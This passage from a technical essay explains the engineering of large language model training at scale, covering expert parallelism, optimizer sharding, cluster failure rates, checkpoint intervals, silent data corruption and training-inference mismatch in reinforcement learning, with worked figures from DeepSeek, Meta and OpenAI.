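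Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and puts different experts on different chips. If 64 chips share the 384 experts of a layer, each chip holds six. The software sends every token to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then returns the results. Every chip exchanges data with every other chip twice per MoE layer, or 116 times in one forward pass of DeepSeek-V3.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that, before optimization, this traffic takes about 20 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time when it stays inside a fast domain and 40 to 60 percent when it crosses between servers. NVIDIA reduced the time chips spend waiting for this traffic to under 5 percent by sending tokens for one micro-batch while computing another. This overlap makes matrix multiplication about 20 percent less efficient because the communication routine occupies part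 of each chip.

DeepSeek worked out when the network is fast enough to hide the traffic completely. For each token it receives, an expert multiplies by three matrices with h × d entries each, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d is the expert's width. At two operations per entry, that makes 6hd operations. The token travels to the expert in FP8 and the result returns in BF16, which makes h + 2h = 3h bytes. The ratio is

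6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

Communication can overlap fully with computation if the chip performs no more than about 6,100 operations in the time it takes to transfer one byte. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second therefore needs a bandwidth of at least 163 gigabytes per second. The illustrative network provides only 50, so the experts' traffic would have to stay inside a domain, where links are about ten times as fast.

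This condition depends on the width of the experts, not their number. Halving the width doubles the bandwidth needed, so the trend towards many small experts requires faster networks.

To come close to the ideal, *DeepSeek-V4* divides the experts into small groups called waves. While the chips compute one wave, they receive the tokens for the next and send out the results of the previous one. DeepSeek published the code for this, so other labs can use it.

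Attention layers have no experts, so the best way to split them across chips differs from the best way to split expert layers. Older software tied the two splits together. In NVIDIA's example with 256 chips, the settings for attention allowed the experts of a layer to spread over at most 8 chips. Newer software allows the two splits to be set separately, so the experts can spread over 64. Combining methods doesn't remove communication overhead, though. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) found near-ideal scaling only where communication was negligible or the network was perfectly provisioned. On the supercomputer JUPITER, the efficiency of three such combinations dropped to around 75 percent.

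### When a better optimizer breaks the sharding

Sharded data parallelism suits optimizers like AdamW, which treat each parameter separately, so a chip can update its shard without access to the rest of the matrix. But Muon works on whole matrices, so it needs all of a matrix's gradients at once.

Standard software splits matrices across chips. According to *DMuon* (2026), ZeRO joins many parameters into one long list and cuts it wherever a chip's share ends, often in the middle of a matrix. Another common version cuts every matrix by rows. Gathering each whole matrix on every chip fixes this, but all N chips then repeat the same calculation, and the gathering adds traffic between them at every step.

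DeepSeek instead assigns whole matrices to chips. For matrices outside the experts, it tries to give each chip about the same amount, which is a packing problem. The communication routines need shares of equal size, so the software pads the smaller ones. For example, matrices of sizes 5, 4, 3 and 3 can go to two chips as 5 + 3 and 4 + 3. Padding the second share from 7 to 8 raises the total from 15 to 16, or by about 7 percent.

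In DeepSeek's runs, each chip handled at most five of these matrices, and padding typically added less than 10 percent to the memory. DeepSeek also limited how many chips shared one set of matrices. With more chips than that, several groups repeated the same calculation, which used extra computation to save memory. The experts were easier to handle because they consist of so many small matrices that the software can divide them almost evenly without cutting any.

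Other groups solved the same problem differently. In *MatrixFSDP* (2026), the backward pass delivers the full gradient of each matrix to the one chip that stores it, so the optimizer step needs no further communication. The open lab Prime Intellect at first had each chip collect the pieces of its own matrices. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the many overlapping transfers congested the network on a large number of servers. The lab fixed this by replacing them with a single coordinated exchange among all chips.

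The conflict follows from Muon's definition, so engineers could foresee it without a large run. The congestion is better evidence that scale brings problems that are hard to predict from smaller runs, but Prime Intellect found and published a fix.

V4's compressed attention caused a similar problem. For very long texts, the software gives each chip a stretch of the sequence, a method called context parallelism. Some of V4's layers compress the keys and values of tokens in groups of four, and a group can be split between two chips. Each chip therefore sends its last few uncompressed entries to its neighbour before the chips exchange the compressed ones.

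Even adding up gradients can go wrong with more chips, because of the rounding problem in long sums. If each chip adds 1 to an FP16 total, the sum is correct for 1,000 chips but stops at 2,048 for 10,000. Dwarkesh repeats an unconfirmed rumour that an error of this kind slowed OpenAI's first attempts to train GPT-4. DeepSeek's FP32 sums for V4's experts avoid such errors because each chip sends its gradients directly to the chip that uses them instead of passing on partial sums.

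### Clusters that span several buildings

The largest clusters no longer fit in one building. Meta's Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster with tens of thousands of chips, spans multiple buildings. Meta explained in 2026 that an extra layer of switches, called backend aggregation, joins the buildings' networks. This layer can also link whole regions, with 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions.

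Longer connections need switches with larger buffers. When a switch is about to run out of buffer space, it signals the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving until the signal takes effect. On a 10-kilometre cable carrying 800 gigabits per second, about 10 megabytes arrive in that time. Meta therefore uses switches with large buffers for the long connections and puts switches with small buffers close to the aggregation layer.

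The links between buildings also have less capacity than the networks inside them. At Meta, the switches within a building can typically send about 4.5 times as much traffic towards the aggregation layer as those links can carry. If V4-Pro's sharding software sent all its parameter traffic through them, the bandwidth in the example would fall from 3.6 to 0.8 terabytes per second. Communication would take 12 seconds per step, and adding chips beyond about 2,300 would no longer help.

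Software that takes the layout into account can avoid most of this traffic. If each region holds a full copy of the model and adds up its own gradients first, two regions only need to exchange their totals. In BF16, V4-Pro's totals are 3.2 terabytes in each direction, which a 16-petabit-per-second link could in theory carry in about 2 milliseconds.

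## What breaks in a cluster of a hundred thousand chips?

All these ways of dividing a model require every chip to finish its part of every step. With sharded data parallelism, each chip may store parameters that no other chip has but that all the others need for the next layer. If one chip fails, the all-gather that collects these parameters never finishes. The other chips wait until the software times out and ends the job, and the engineers then restart it from the last checkpoint.

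Ordinary data centres cope with failures much more easily than training clusters do. In slides on fault-tolerant systems, Meta's Dan Rabinovitsj says that ordinary data centres run millions of separate workloads, which degrade gradually, while a training cluster runs a single workload that one failed chip can halt.

A slow chip also delays all the others. If one of 100,000 chips takes 10 percent longer on every step, the whole job slows down as much as if it had lost about 9,000 chips.

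### From one server to a whole cluster

Meta studied failures in its research clusters and published the results in 2024. In a cluster of about 2,000 servers with eight A100 chips each, it found about 6.5 failures per thousand servers per day. A single server would therefore run for about five months between failures. A job that needs all its servers stops as soon as any one of them fails, so the rates add up:

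time between failures = 1 day / (number of servers × 0.0065)

A job on 16,384 chips (2,048 servers) would have 13.3 failures a day, or one every 1.8 hours. A job on 131,072 chips would have about 106 a day, or one every 14 minutes. Both figures are projections, because the cluster had only about 16,000 chips and divided them among many jobs.

The formula assumes that servers fail independently and at a constant rate. Lockwood, in *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, describes Meta's model as a set of servers connected in series, and finds little in the study that would surprise people who have worked with supercomputers. Supercomputer operators dealt with this problem long before language models became large.

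Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on a smaller cluster of 16,384 chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours, and 47 planned ones. Faulty chips caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, or 35 percent, and chips and their memory together caused about half.

The unexpected interruptions amount to 3.8 per thousand servers per day, so the projection of 1.8 hours was too pessimistic for this newer cluster. One cluster's failure rate is only a rough guide to another's.

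The Llama 3 team also had trouble with the power supply. In a synchronous job, the chips tend to start and pause computing at the same time. Tom's Hardware reports that the resulting swings in power use sometimes reached tens of megawatts and strained the grid. With 100,000 of the same chips, the swings would be about six times as large.

### Prometheus in its first year

Meta's newest figures come from Prometheus, the cluster that spans several buildings and whose first phase trained Muse Wonder, a frontier model from 2026. ServerNews, citing The Register's coverage of Meta's account, reports that the new cluster had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips, so a job on 8,000 chips would have stopped about every 86 seconds. Over the following year, Meta cut the rate by 99 percent, to about 11 a day.

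*Inside Prometheus*, by the Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), gives a different measure, the average number of chip-hours between interruptions. A thousand chips running for one hour make 1,000 chip-hours. The average was about 47,000 during the Muse Wonder runs, and later changes, including firmware fixes, raised it to more than 54,000.

Converting all the figures to this unit makes them easier to compare. The last column projects each rate to a single job on 100,000 chips.

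| Cluster or run | Chip-hours between interruptions | Time between interruptions on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's research cluster | 29,500 | 18 minutes |
| Llama 3, unexpected interruptions only | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| Prometheus when new | 192 | 7 seconds |
| Prometheus a year later | 17,500 | 10 minutes |
| Muse Wonder runs | 47,000 | 28 minutes |
| Prometheus after further fixes | 54,000 | 32 minutes |
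| Meta's target | 100,000 | 60 minutes |

The two sets of figures for Prometheus don't agree. At one interruption every 47,000 chip-hours, 8,000 chips would have about 4 interruptions a day, not 11. The higher count may cover an earlier period or more kinds of interruption. ServerNews reports that Meta's targets are 2 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips and 100,000 chip-hours between interruptions, which do agree.

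Per chip, the Muse Wonder runs were about as reliable as the Llama 3 run two years earlier. If planned interruptions are included, the Llama 3 run averaged one interruption every 45,600 chip-hours. The newer chips do more computation per hour, so the same amount of training is now interrupted fewer times. But much of Meta's work over the year went into making the new generation of hardware as reliable as the old one.

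OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4.5. In a recorded conversation the company published in 2025, its engineers said failures were frequent early in the run and became much rarer once they had found the main causes. Rabinovitsj notes that Meta saw more failures at first because it adopted new hardware early. Some of the failures in record-sized runs may therefore happen because the chips are new rather than because there are so many of them. A lab that builds the same cluster a year later can start with better firmware and tests.

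### Spare chips and spare copies

The very fast links that join chips into a domain were one source of trouble in Prometheus. Each domain has 72 chips, up from 8 in the previous generation of servers. According to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, each domain contains 5,184 signal connections. ServerNews reports that Meta had to keep more than 600,000 connections working in total, and that even a small drop in signal quality made links reconnect frequently.

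To have only one fault a day, a cluster with 600,000 connections would need each one to work for more than 1,600 years on average. Meta now runs stress tests to find weak connections before a system goes into service, and monitors the connections continuously afterwards.

Meta also uses only 64 of the 72 chips in each domain and keeps the other eight running as spares. When a chip fails, a spare takes over. The job still stops, but the engineers don't have to wait for a repair or find another domain. However, 11 percent of the chips normally do no training.

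Eight spares are far more than single-chip failures require. At 47,000 chip-hours between interruptions, a domain would have on average only about 0.26 broken chips, even if every interruption were a broken chip and every repair took a week. The larger reserve helps when a fault or repair takes out a whole server. It also leaves 64 working chips, which makes it easier to divide the model evenly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 384 experts, for example, divide evenly among 64 chips but not among 72.

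Meta's other method keeps most of the cluster training during a fault. The cluster holds several complete copies of the model, each on its own group of chips. If a chip fails, only the copy on its group stops training, while the others repeat the interrupted step and continue. Hardwareluxx reports that Meta can restart the affected copy on other hardware.

Suppose 100,000 chips hold 50 copies of a model, an interruption occurs every 28 minutes, and a restart takes half an hour. If every interruption stopped the whole job, the cluster would spend more than half its time restarting. If each interruption stops only one copy, about one of the 50 is down on average, and the cluster loses about 2 percent of its capacity.

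This method requires the cluster to hold more than one copy of the training state, because if a single copy were spread over the entire cluster, the surviving chips would lack the failed chip's parameters. The chips have enough memory for the extra copies. With 2,000 chips per copy, V4-Pro's 25.6 terabytes of training state take up 12.8 gigabytes on each chip.

### How often to save

Full restarts still happen, so the lab must decide how often to save a checkpoint. After each interruption, it has to repeat all the work done since the last save, but saving too often takes up too much time.

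Let δ be the time needed to save, M the average time between interruptions, and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the time. An interruption comes on average halfway through an interval, so each one destroys T/2 of work:

share of time lost = δ/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

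T = √(2δM)

With this interval, the share of time lost is √(2δ/M), so the loss doubles when interruptions are four times as frequent. Supercomputer operators have used this rule since the 1970s.

The table applies it to four jobs with a saving time of 30 seconds. The last column adds a five-minute restart after each interruption.

| Job | Time between interruptions | Best interval | Time lost | Time lost with restarts |
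|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips, Muse Wonder rate | 23.5 hours | 38 minutes | 3% | 3% |
| 16,384 chips, research-cluster rate | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes | 10% | 14% |
| 100,000 chips, Muse Wonder rate | 28 minutes | 5 minutes | 19% | 31% |
| 131,072 chips, research-cluster rate | 14 minutes | under 4 minutes | 27% | 47% |

The rule is approximate and slightly overstates the loss when interruptions come this often. Even so, a lab with 2,000 chips can use simple recovery software and lose little computing time, while a lab with 131,072 chips would lose nearly half of its computing time with the same software.

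If saving a checkpoint took one second instead of 30, the loss in the last row would fall from 27 to 5 percent, not counting restarts. With AdamW, a full checkpoint of V4-Pro takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 19.2 terabytes, because the software doesn't need to save the gradients. Writing that to shared storage in 30 seconds requires 640 gigabytes per second. But if 100,000 chips each save a different part, each copies only 192 megabytes. The chips can quickly copy this into their servers' ordinary memory and resume training while the servers write it to storage. ServerNews reports that Meta's system saves checkpoints to several tiers of storage.

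Lee and colleagues report a goodput of more than 85 percent for Muse Wonder's pre-training and more than 90 percent for its reinforcement learning. Goodput is the share of a cluster's capacity that goes into useful work, but companies define it differently. Lockwood notes that Meta's 2024 study used the word for the overall utilization of a cluster, which is not the usual meaning. To lose less than 15 percent on 100,000 chips at Muse Wonder's failure rate, a lab would have to save checkpoints faster than assumed in the table or keep most copies of the model running during a fault.

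### Wrong results without an error message

Every fault described so far stops the job, so operators know something is wrong. Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because the faulty chip keeps running. A weak circuit may multiply incorrectly only at certain temperatures or for certain inputs. Error-correcting codes protect much of a chip's memory, but they usually can't detect multiplication errors.

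The damage depends on which bit is wrong. BF16 uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If the highest exponent bit of 0.01 flips, the number grows to about 3 × 10³⁶, and the error will probably show up at once in the loss or the gradients. If the last bit of the fraction flips, the number changes by less than 1 percent, which is no worse than ordinary rounding. An error in between, such as a doubled value, may do harm without being noticed.

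The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs in the calculation. If a doubled gradient comes from one of 10,000 equal shares of the batch, averaging reduces the error to about 0.01 percent of the total, but it doesn't reduce an error that occurs afterward. If a chip always errs in the same direction, the damage can also accumulate, as it did with the rounding errors in FlashAttention.

Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two when it trained its first Gemini models in 2023. At Llama 3's rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would have one about every day and a half. The true rate may be higher, since Meta's count includes only the cases engineers noticed.

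If a lab notices an error late, its newest checkpoints already contain it. Keeping every checkpoint would take too much storage, since saving V4-Pro's 19.2 terabytes every 3.7 minutes for a week would fill more than 50 petabytes. A lab can instead keep all the recent checkpoints and a few older ones, but then it loses more work when it has to go back a long way.

A lab that keeps complete copies of the model on different chips can detect some errors with little extra computation. After each update, all the copies should be identical, bit for bit. The software can check this by computing a checksum, a short number derived from all the parameters, for each copy. If the checksums differ, something went wrong in one copy. But they will still match if a chip produced a wrong gradient before the gradients were averaged, because every copy then receives the same wrong update.

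### A bug in a sum

Software can also produce wrong results on healthy chips. OpenAI's engineers gave an example in their conversation about GPT-4.5. During the run, they saw several problems with apparently unrelated symptoms and voted on the most likely cause. The actual cause had received the fewest votes. It was a bug in torch.sum, a function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, the public software library most labs use. For certain rare data, the function accessed the wrong place in memory. Fixing the bug made all the symptoms disappear.

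Such bugs exist at any scale but are easier to notice on larger clusters. Suppose a bug has a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring on each chip at each step. On 100 chips it would appear about once in a million steps, so it would probably never appear in a run of 350,000 steps. On 100,000 chips it would appear about once in a thousand steps, or about 350 times in the same run. Once someone fixes the bug in the public library, every other lab can use the fixed version.

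By contrast, Dwarkesh tells a second-hand, unconfirmed story in which the size of the cluster itself caused an error in 16-bit sums during GPT-4's training.

### Running the same step twice

When a result looks suspicious, engineers can return to a checkpoint and repeat the step, but with ordinary software they can't tell whether a different answer comes from a faulty chip. Even healthy chips may give slightly different answers, because the order of the additions varies.

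Deterministic kernels, such as the routines DeepSeek wrote for V4, remove this ambiguity. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip, and a deterministic one always gives the same bits for the same input. For example, it can store each partial result separately and then add them in a fixed order. This takes extra memory and can slow the calculation, because early results have to wait for late ones.

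When every part of a training step is deterministic, a repeat should match the original exactly. If it doesn't, a hardware fault is a likely explanation. Comparing checksums for each chip can show where the results first diverged. Without checksums, engineers can repeat the step on different halves of the cluster, then keep halving the group that contains the fault. For a fault that occurs every time, 14 rounds are enough to find one bad server among 12,500. An intermittent fault may take many more. Google used this kind of replay to isolate faulty hardware while training Gemini.

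If the repeat does match the original, the engineers can look for a cause in the data, software or mathematics. They can change one part of the calculation at a time, as Qiu and Yao did with FlashAttention, and be sure that change caused any difference in the result.

A match doesn't prove that the chips are healthy, though. A permanently damaged circuit may return the same wrong answer every time, so the repeat should run on different chips. Software bugs can also cause a mismatch that looks like broken hardware. For example, a bug that reads the wrong place in memory may find different numbers there each time.

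Exact replay also becomes harder when a cluster keeps training through faults. If one copy of the model drops out and the others take over its share of the batch, the software sums the gradients in different groups, which changes how the totals are rounded. To reproduce such a step, the lab needs a record of which copies were running and how the software divided the text among them.

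## Can a lab reach a new capability without first solving the problems of a larger run?

A lab can finish a run without tracing a fault to its cause. Google got PaLM past its loss spikes by skipping batches, without knowing why the spikes occurred. The strong form of the claim about scale is that developers must solve the new problems of a larger run before a new capability can exist. This could mean that the lab needs every remedy when the run starts, or that the run must get past each problem before the model is good enough, which gives the lab weeks or months to find a remedy. Either way, the claim assumes that no smaller run could lead to the same capability.

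### How a falling loss becomes a skill

Pre-training lowers the loss, but people judge a model by what it can do. If a question has only one correct answer, k tokens long, the two are related by

chance of a fully correct answer = e^(−kL)

where L is the average loss on the answer's tokens. This follows from the definition of the loss as −ln p, because adding up logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities. For an answer of 20 tokens:

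| Average loss on the answer | Typical chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.30 | 74% | 0.2% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 67% |

On a 100-question test without partial credit, a model with a loss of 0.30 would most likely score 0, and one with a loss of 0.05 would most likely score about 37. Anyone who tested only those two models would conclude that the skill had appeared suddenly, although the chance of getting each token right had risen only from 74 to 95 percent.

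Scoring need not explain every sudden skill. A model may also learn a method within a short stretch of training, so that the loss on the relevant tokens does fall quickly. The overall loss would barely change. If one token in 10,000 belongs to answers that use the method, and the loss on those tokens falls from 0.50 to 0.02, the overall loss falls by only about 0.00005.

An unsolved problem therefore matters to the extent that it raises the loss on the relevant text. In the FlashAttention-3 experiment, rounding errors raised the final loss by 0.2, or by 0.01 to 0.02 after a partial fix. If the average loss per token on a 20-token answer rose by the same amounts, the larger increase would make a correct answer 55 times less likely, and the smaller ones would make it 18 to 33 percent less likely. A lab could probably make up for the smaller increases with more training. A flawed run can still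 be worthwhile, as DeepSeek's unstable test of hyper-connections was.

### Repairing a run that has already started

Labs applied several remedies in the middle of a run. Arcee turned on z-loss when its engineers saw a logit growing, and OpenAI found the torch.sum bug while training GPT-4.5.

Rolling back to a checkpoint gives engineers time for such repairs, but the run loses more work the more often spikes occur. If the engineers go back 100 steps after each spike, as Google did with PaLM, a run with a spike every 1,000 steps loses 10 percent of its work. With a spike every 200 steps it loses half, and with one every 100 steps it makes no progress.

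*DeepSeek-V4* calls rollbacks inadequate as a long-term solution because the spikes came back. A checkpoint from 100 steps earlier has nearly the same parameters, so if those parameters make the model prone to spikes, returning to it changes little.

Restarts can also work on one model and fail on a larger one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from Alibaba's Qwen team, and found that runs diverged midway on multiple occasions. Runs on a dense model of 8 billion parameters recovered when restarted from a stable checkpoint, but Llama 4 Scout, an MoE model with 17 billion active parameters, remained unstable even after repeated restarts.

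The team looked for a bug in their code and found none. Size may not explain the difference, because Scout is also a mixture-of-experts model and the smaller model isn't. The team didn't have to invent a remedy, because CISPO, another published algorithm, trained both models without this problem.

### A smaller model with better training

A lab can also avoid the larger run. DeepSeek compared the base versions of three of its models, meaning the models as they were before post-training. V3.2-Base is the oldest. The scores are percentages from DeepSeek's own tests:

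| | V3.2-Base | V4-Flash-Base | V4-Pro-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| Simple-QA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts from memory) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
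| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek did not need a larger model to improve on most of V3.2-Base's benchmark scores. V4-Flash-Base has 42 percent of V3.2-Base's total parameters and 35 percent of its active parameters, but it scored higher on 17 of the 24 benchmarks in the full comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes this to better architecture, data and training methods.

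However, the smaller model also had to be stable. DeepSeek trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens and used the same clamping and constrained mixing matrices as V4-Pro. By the 6ND rule, Flash's run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of V4-Pro's total. A lab that takes this route still needs most of the remedies, but it can try them with less compute.

Some capabilities depend on size more than others. V4-Pro's lead over Flash is greatest on questions that require factual knowledge. DeepSeek expected this because a model with more parameters can retain more of its training data. After post-training, Flash performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks if it can generate more text before answering, but it still trails on knowledge and on the hardest tasks that require many steps of tool use.

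OpenAI may have done the same with GPT-5. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. This is an outside estimate, and the exact figures are uncertain. Until about 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training so effective that, by Epoch's rough estimate, a lab could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods would give the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million with the older ones.

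According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because they weren't mature enough. A larger model takes longer and costs more to run on practice tasks, so every experiment is slower, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. If Epoch is right, OpenAI reached a better model without solving a problem of the larger one.

Such a comparison covers only the final run. Epoch thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI spent more on experiments. It also points out that a larger model may have generated training text for a smaller one, in which case the smaller run depends on somebody having finished the larger one. Epoch expected the saving to be temporary, because labs had increased post-training so quickly that it would soon take up much of the total compute. It predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model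 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

By contrast, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly outperforming the best rival models, according to Epoch AI. Meta trained it on 32,000 H100 chips and 30 trillion tokens, twice as many of each as for Llama 3, according to *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026).

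Neither Quirk and colleagues nor Epoch mentions a delay, describes a technical failure or explains what became of Behemoth. The model is therefore evidence that a larger run isn't sufficient for a new capability, but not that an unsolved instability held Meta back. The rumour that expert-choice routing spoiled Llama 4 doesn't supply that missing evidence.

### When one program writes and another learns

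If Epoch is right, OpenAI's saving came from reinforcement learning, which has problems of its own and can't replace pre-training altogether. In the setup that Khatri and colleagues used, the model writes 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the 16. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The optimizer then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

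If all 16 attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 0.005 percent chance of a correct answer, as in the first row of the table on loss, will get at least one right in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of 16 attempts. With a 1.8 percent chance, it will do so in about a quarter of them. Pre-training has to get the model to succeed at a skill some of the time before this kind of reinforcement learning can improve it.

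Training–inference mismatch arises because labs use two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, runs the model quickly to generate the answers. A training engine, such as Megatron, then recomputes the probability of every token in those answers and calculates the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they produce slightly different probabilities.

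The difference distorts what the model learns. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 50 percent in a certain place and the training engine gives it 40. The token will turn up in about 50 of 100 answers, although the model that the optimizer is adjusting would have written it in only 40. Engineers can correct this by multiplying the token's gradient by

ratio = training probability / inference probability = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

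As Dwarkesh notes, such small differences don't matter to someone only using the model. They matter in training because errors in the same direction build up over many updates, while random errors average out.

The reward belongs to the whole answer, so an exact correction has to multiply the ratios of all its tokens. With a ratio of 0.999 per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens gets

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

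The answer would barely influence the model. If the ratio were 1.001 instead, the answer would count about 22,000 times as much as normal.

The example is realistic. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two engines on about 20 million tokens of answers to mathematics problems. It estimated the KL divergence, here the average of −ln(ratio) per token, at 0.00064 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Over 10,000 tokens, this gives a typical ratio of about 0.002. The ratios must still average 1 over all possible answers, so a few answers have enormous ratios, and one of them can dominate a batch.

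For this reason, most algorithms correct each token separately. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, worked out when that is justified. If each ratio is 1 + δ and the δ's are small, then

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

For 100 tokens with δ = −0.001, the product is 0.905 and the sum is 0.9, which is close enough. For 10,000 tokens, the product is 0.00005 and the sum is −9, which is meaningless. The two engines therefore have to agree more closely as answers get longer.

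The approximation can also fail because the answers come from an outdated version of the model. Generating answers is slow, so labs often split a large set of them into several portions and update the model after each one. By the last portion, the model is no longer the one that wrote the answers. Zheng and colleagues call this policy staleness, and its effect multiplies with that of the mismatch. Labs usually protect against this by clipping, which ignores a token once the updates have moved its probability too far.

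### Why experts make the mismatch worse

A small rounding difference usually stays small in a dense model, but in an MoE model it can change which experts process a token. If two experts have scores of 0.5001 and 0.5000 and only one can be selected, a difference in the fourth decimal place is enough to change the selection.

Ma and colleagues found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model with 30 billion parameters, about 10 percent of routing decisions differed between the engines. For 94 percent of tokens, at least one layer used a different expert. The KL divergence was 0.0015, more than twice the dense model's. The two probabilities for a token differed by more than a factor of two about ten times as often as in the dense model.

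Their remedy is a form of routing replay, in which the inference engine records which experts it selected for each token and the training engine uses the same ones. The training engine still weights the experts by its own router scores, so gradients continue to reach the router. This halved the KL divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's, and made training 3.45 percent slower.

GSPO, the Qwen algorithm that Khatri and colleagues had trouble with, doesn't change the routing and uses one ratio for the whole answer. It adjusts that ratio for the answer's length, so the 10,000-token answer in the example gets a ratio of 0.999 instead of 0.00005. A few tokens with switched experts then have little effect.

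Ma and colleagues compared these methods on a fine-tuned version of the 30-billion-parameter model. GRPO is a common algorithm that uses a separate ratio for each token. Each run's score is the highest average it reached on four mathematics tests.

| Method | Updates per set of answers | Best score | Training collapsed at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 62.2 | 60 |
| GRPO with a cap on the mismatch ratio | 1 | 66.2 | 105 |
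| GRPO with routing replay | 1 | 71.8 | no collapse in 180 steps |
| GRPO | 8 | 48.8 | 120 |
| GSPO | 8 | 66.8 | no collapse in 180 steps |
| GRPO with routing replay | 8 | 68.1 | no collapse in 180 steps |
| GSPO with routing replay | 8 | 69.0 | no collapse in 180 steps |

After step 60 of the first run, more than 10 percent of tokens had probabilities that differed by over a factor of two. With routing replay, the share stayed below 0.01 percent. Each row is a single run, so small differences in score mean little, but the collapses are probably not due to chance. Routing replay also prevented collapse in a programming task and in a smaller DeepSeek model.

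Zheng and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion after hundreds of thousands of chip-hours of experiments on a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. A simple algorithm with ratio correction was the most stable option when the model learned from each set of answers only once. When the team reused answers for several updates, they needed both clipping and routing replay. They also note that routing replay forces the training engine to use experts that the current router might not choose, so the optimizer improves a slightly different model from the one that people will use.

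Capping the ratio is cheaper, but a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an exact formula. If p is the training engine's probability for a token and D is the factor by which the two engines' odds for it differ, then

ratio = p + (1 − p) × D

When D = 2, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99, even though the engines' odds differ by the same factor in both cases. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore mainly cuts tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

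Leaving the ratios uncapped isn't a good alternative. In a trained MoE model, a few extreme disagreements raised the theoretical limit on the gradient's error to more than 20 times what it was with no correction. Yu and colleagues use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant and p is the token's probability, so the cap tightens as the model becomes more certain. This method gave the best average score on three MoE models, but rounding caused a problem for nearly certain tokens, where the cap was finer than the precision of the stored probabilities. Without a lower limit on 1 − p, the average score fell from 34.8 to 29.0.

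DeepSeek addressed the source of the mismatch by writing batch-invariant kernels for V4, which give a token exactly the same result wherever it appears in a batch. An inference engine processes many requests together, and their number keeps changing. Fast routines split up a long sum differently depending on how much work there is, so without batch-invariant kernels, a token's logits can depend on which other requests share the chip.

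For attention, one kernel processes each sequence on a single processing unit of the chip. When too few sequences remain to keep all the units busy, another kernel spreads a sequence over several units but adds the numbers in the same order. DeepSeek uses these kernels throughout pre-training, post-training and text generation, aiming to make all three agree bit for bit. If they do, the ratio is exactly 1 until the next update, and there is no mismatch to correct.

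### How far ahead labs can predict

The mismatch is a problem of small models as well as large ones, so labs can study it cheaply. Whether reinforcement learning as a whole scales predictably is harder to establish, because some failures appear only after long training. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on this question. They fitted the share of test problems the model solves, R, to the compute used, C, with an S-shaped curve:

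R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

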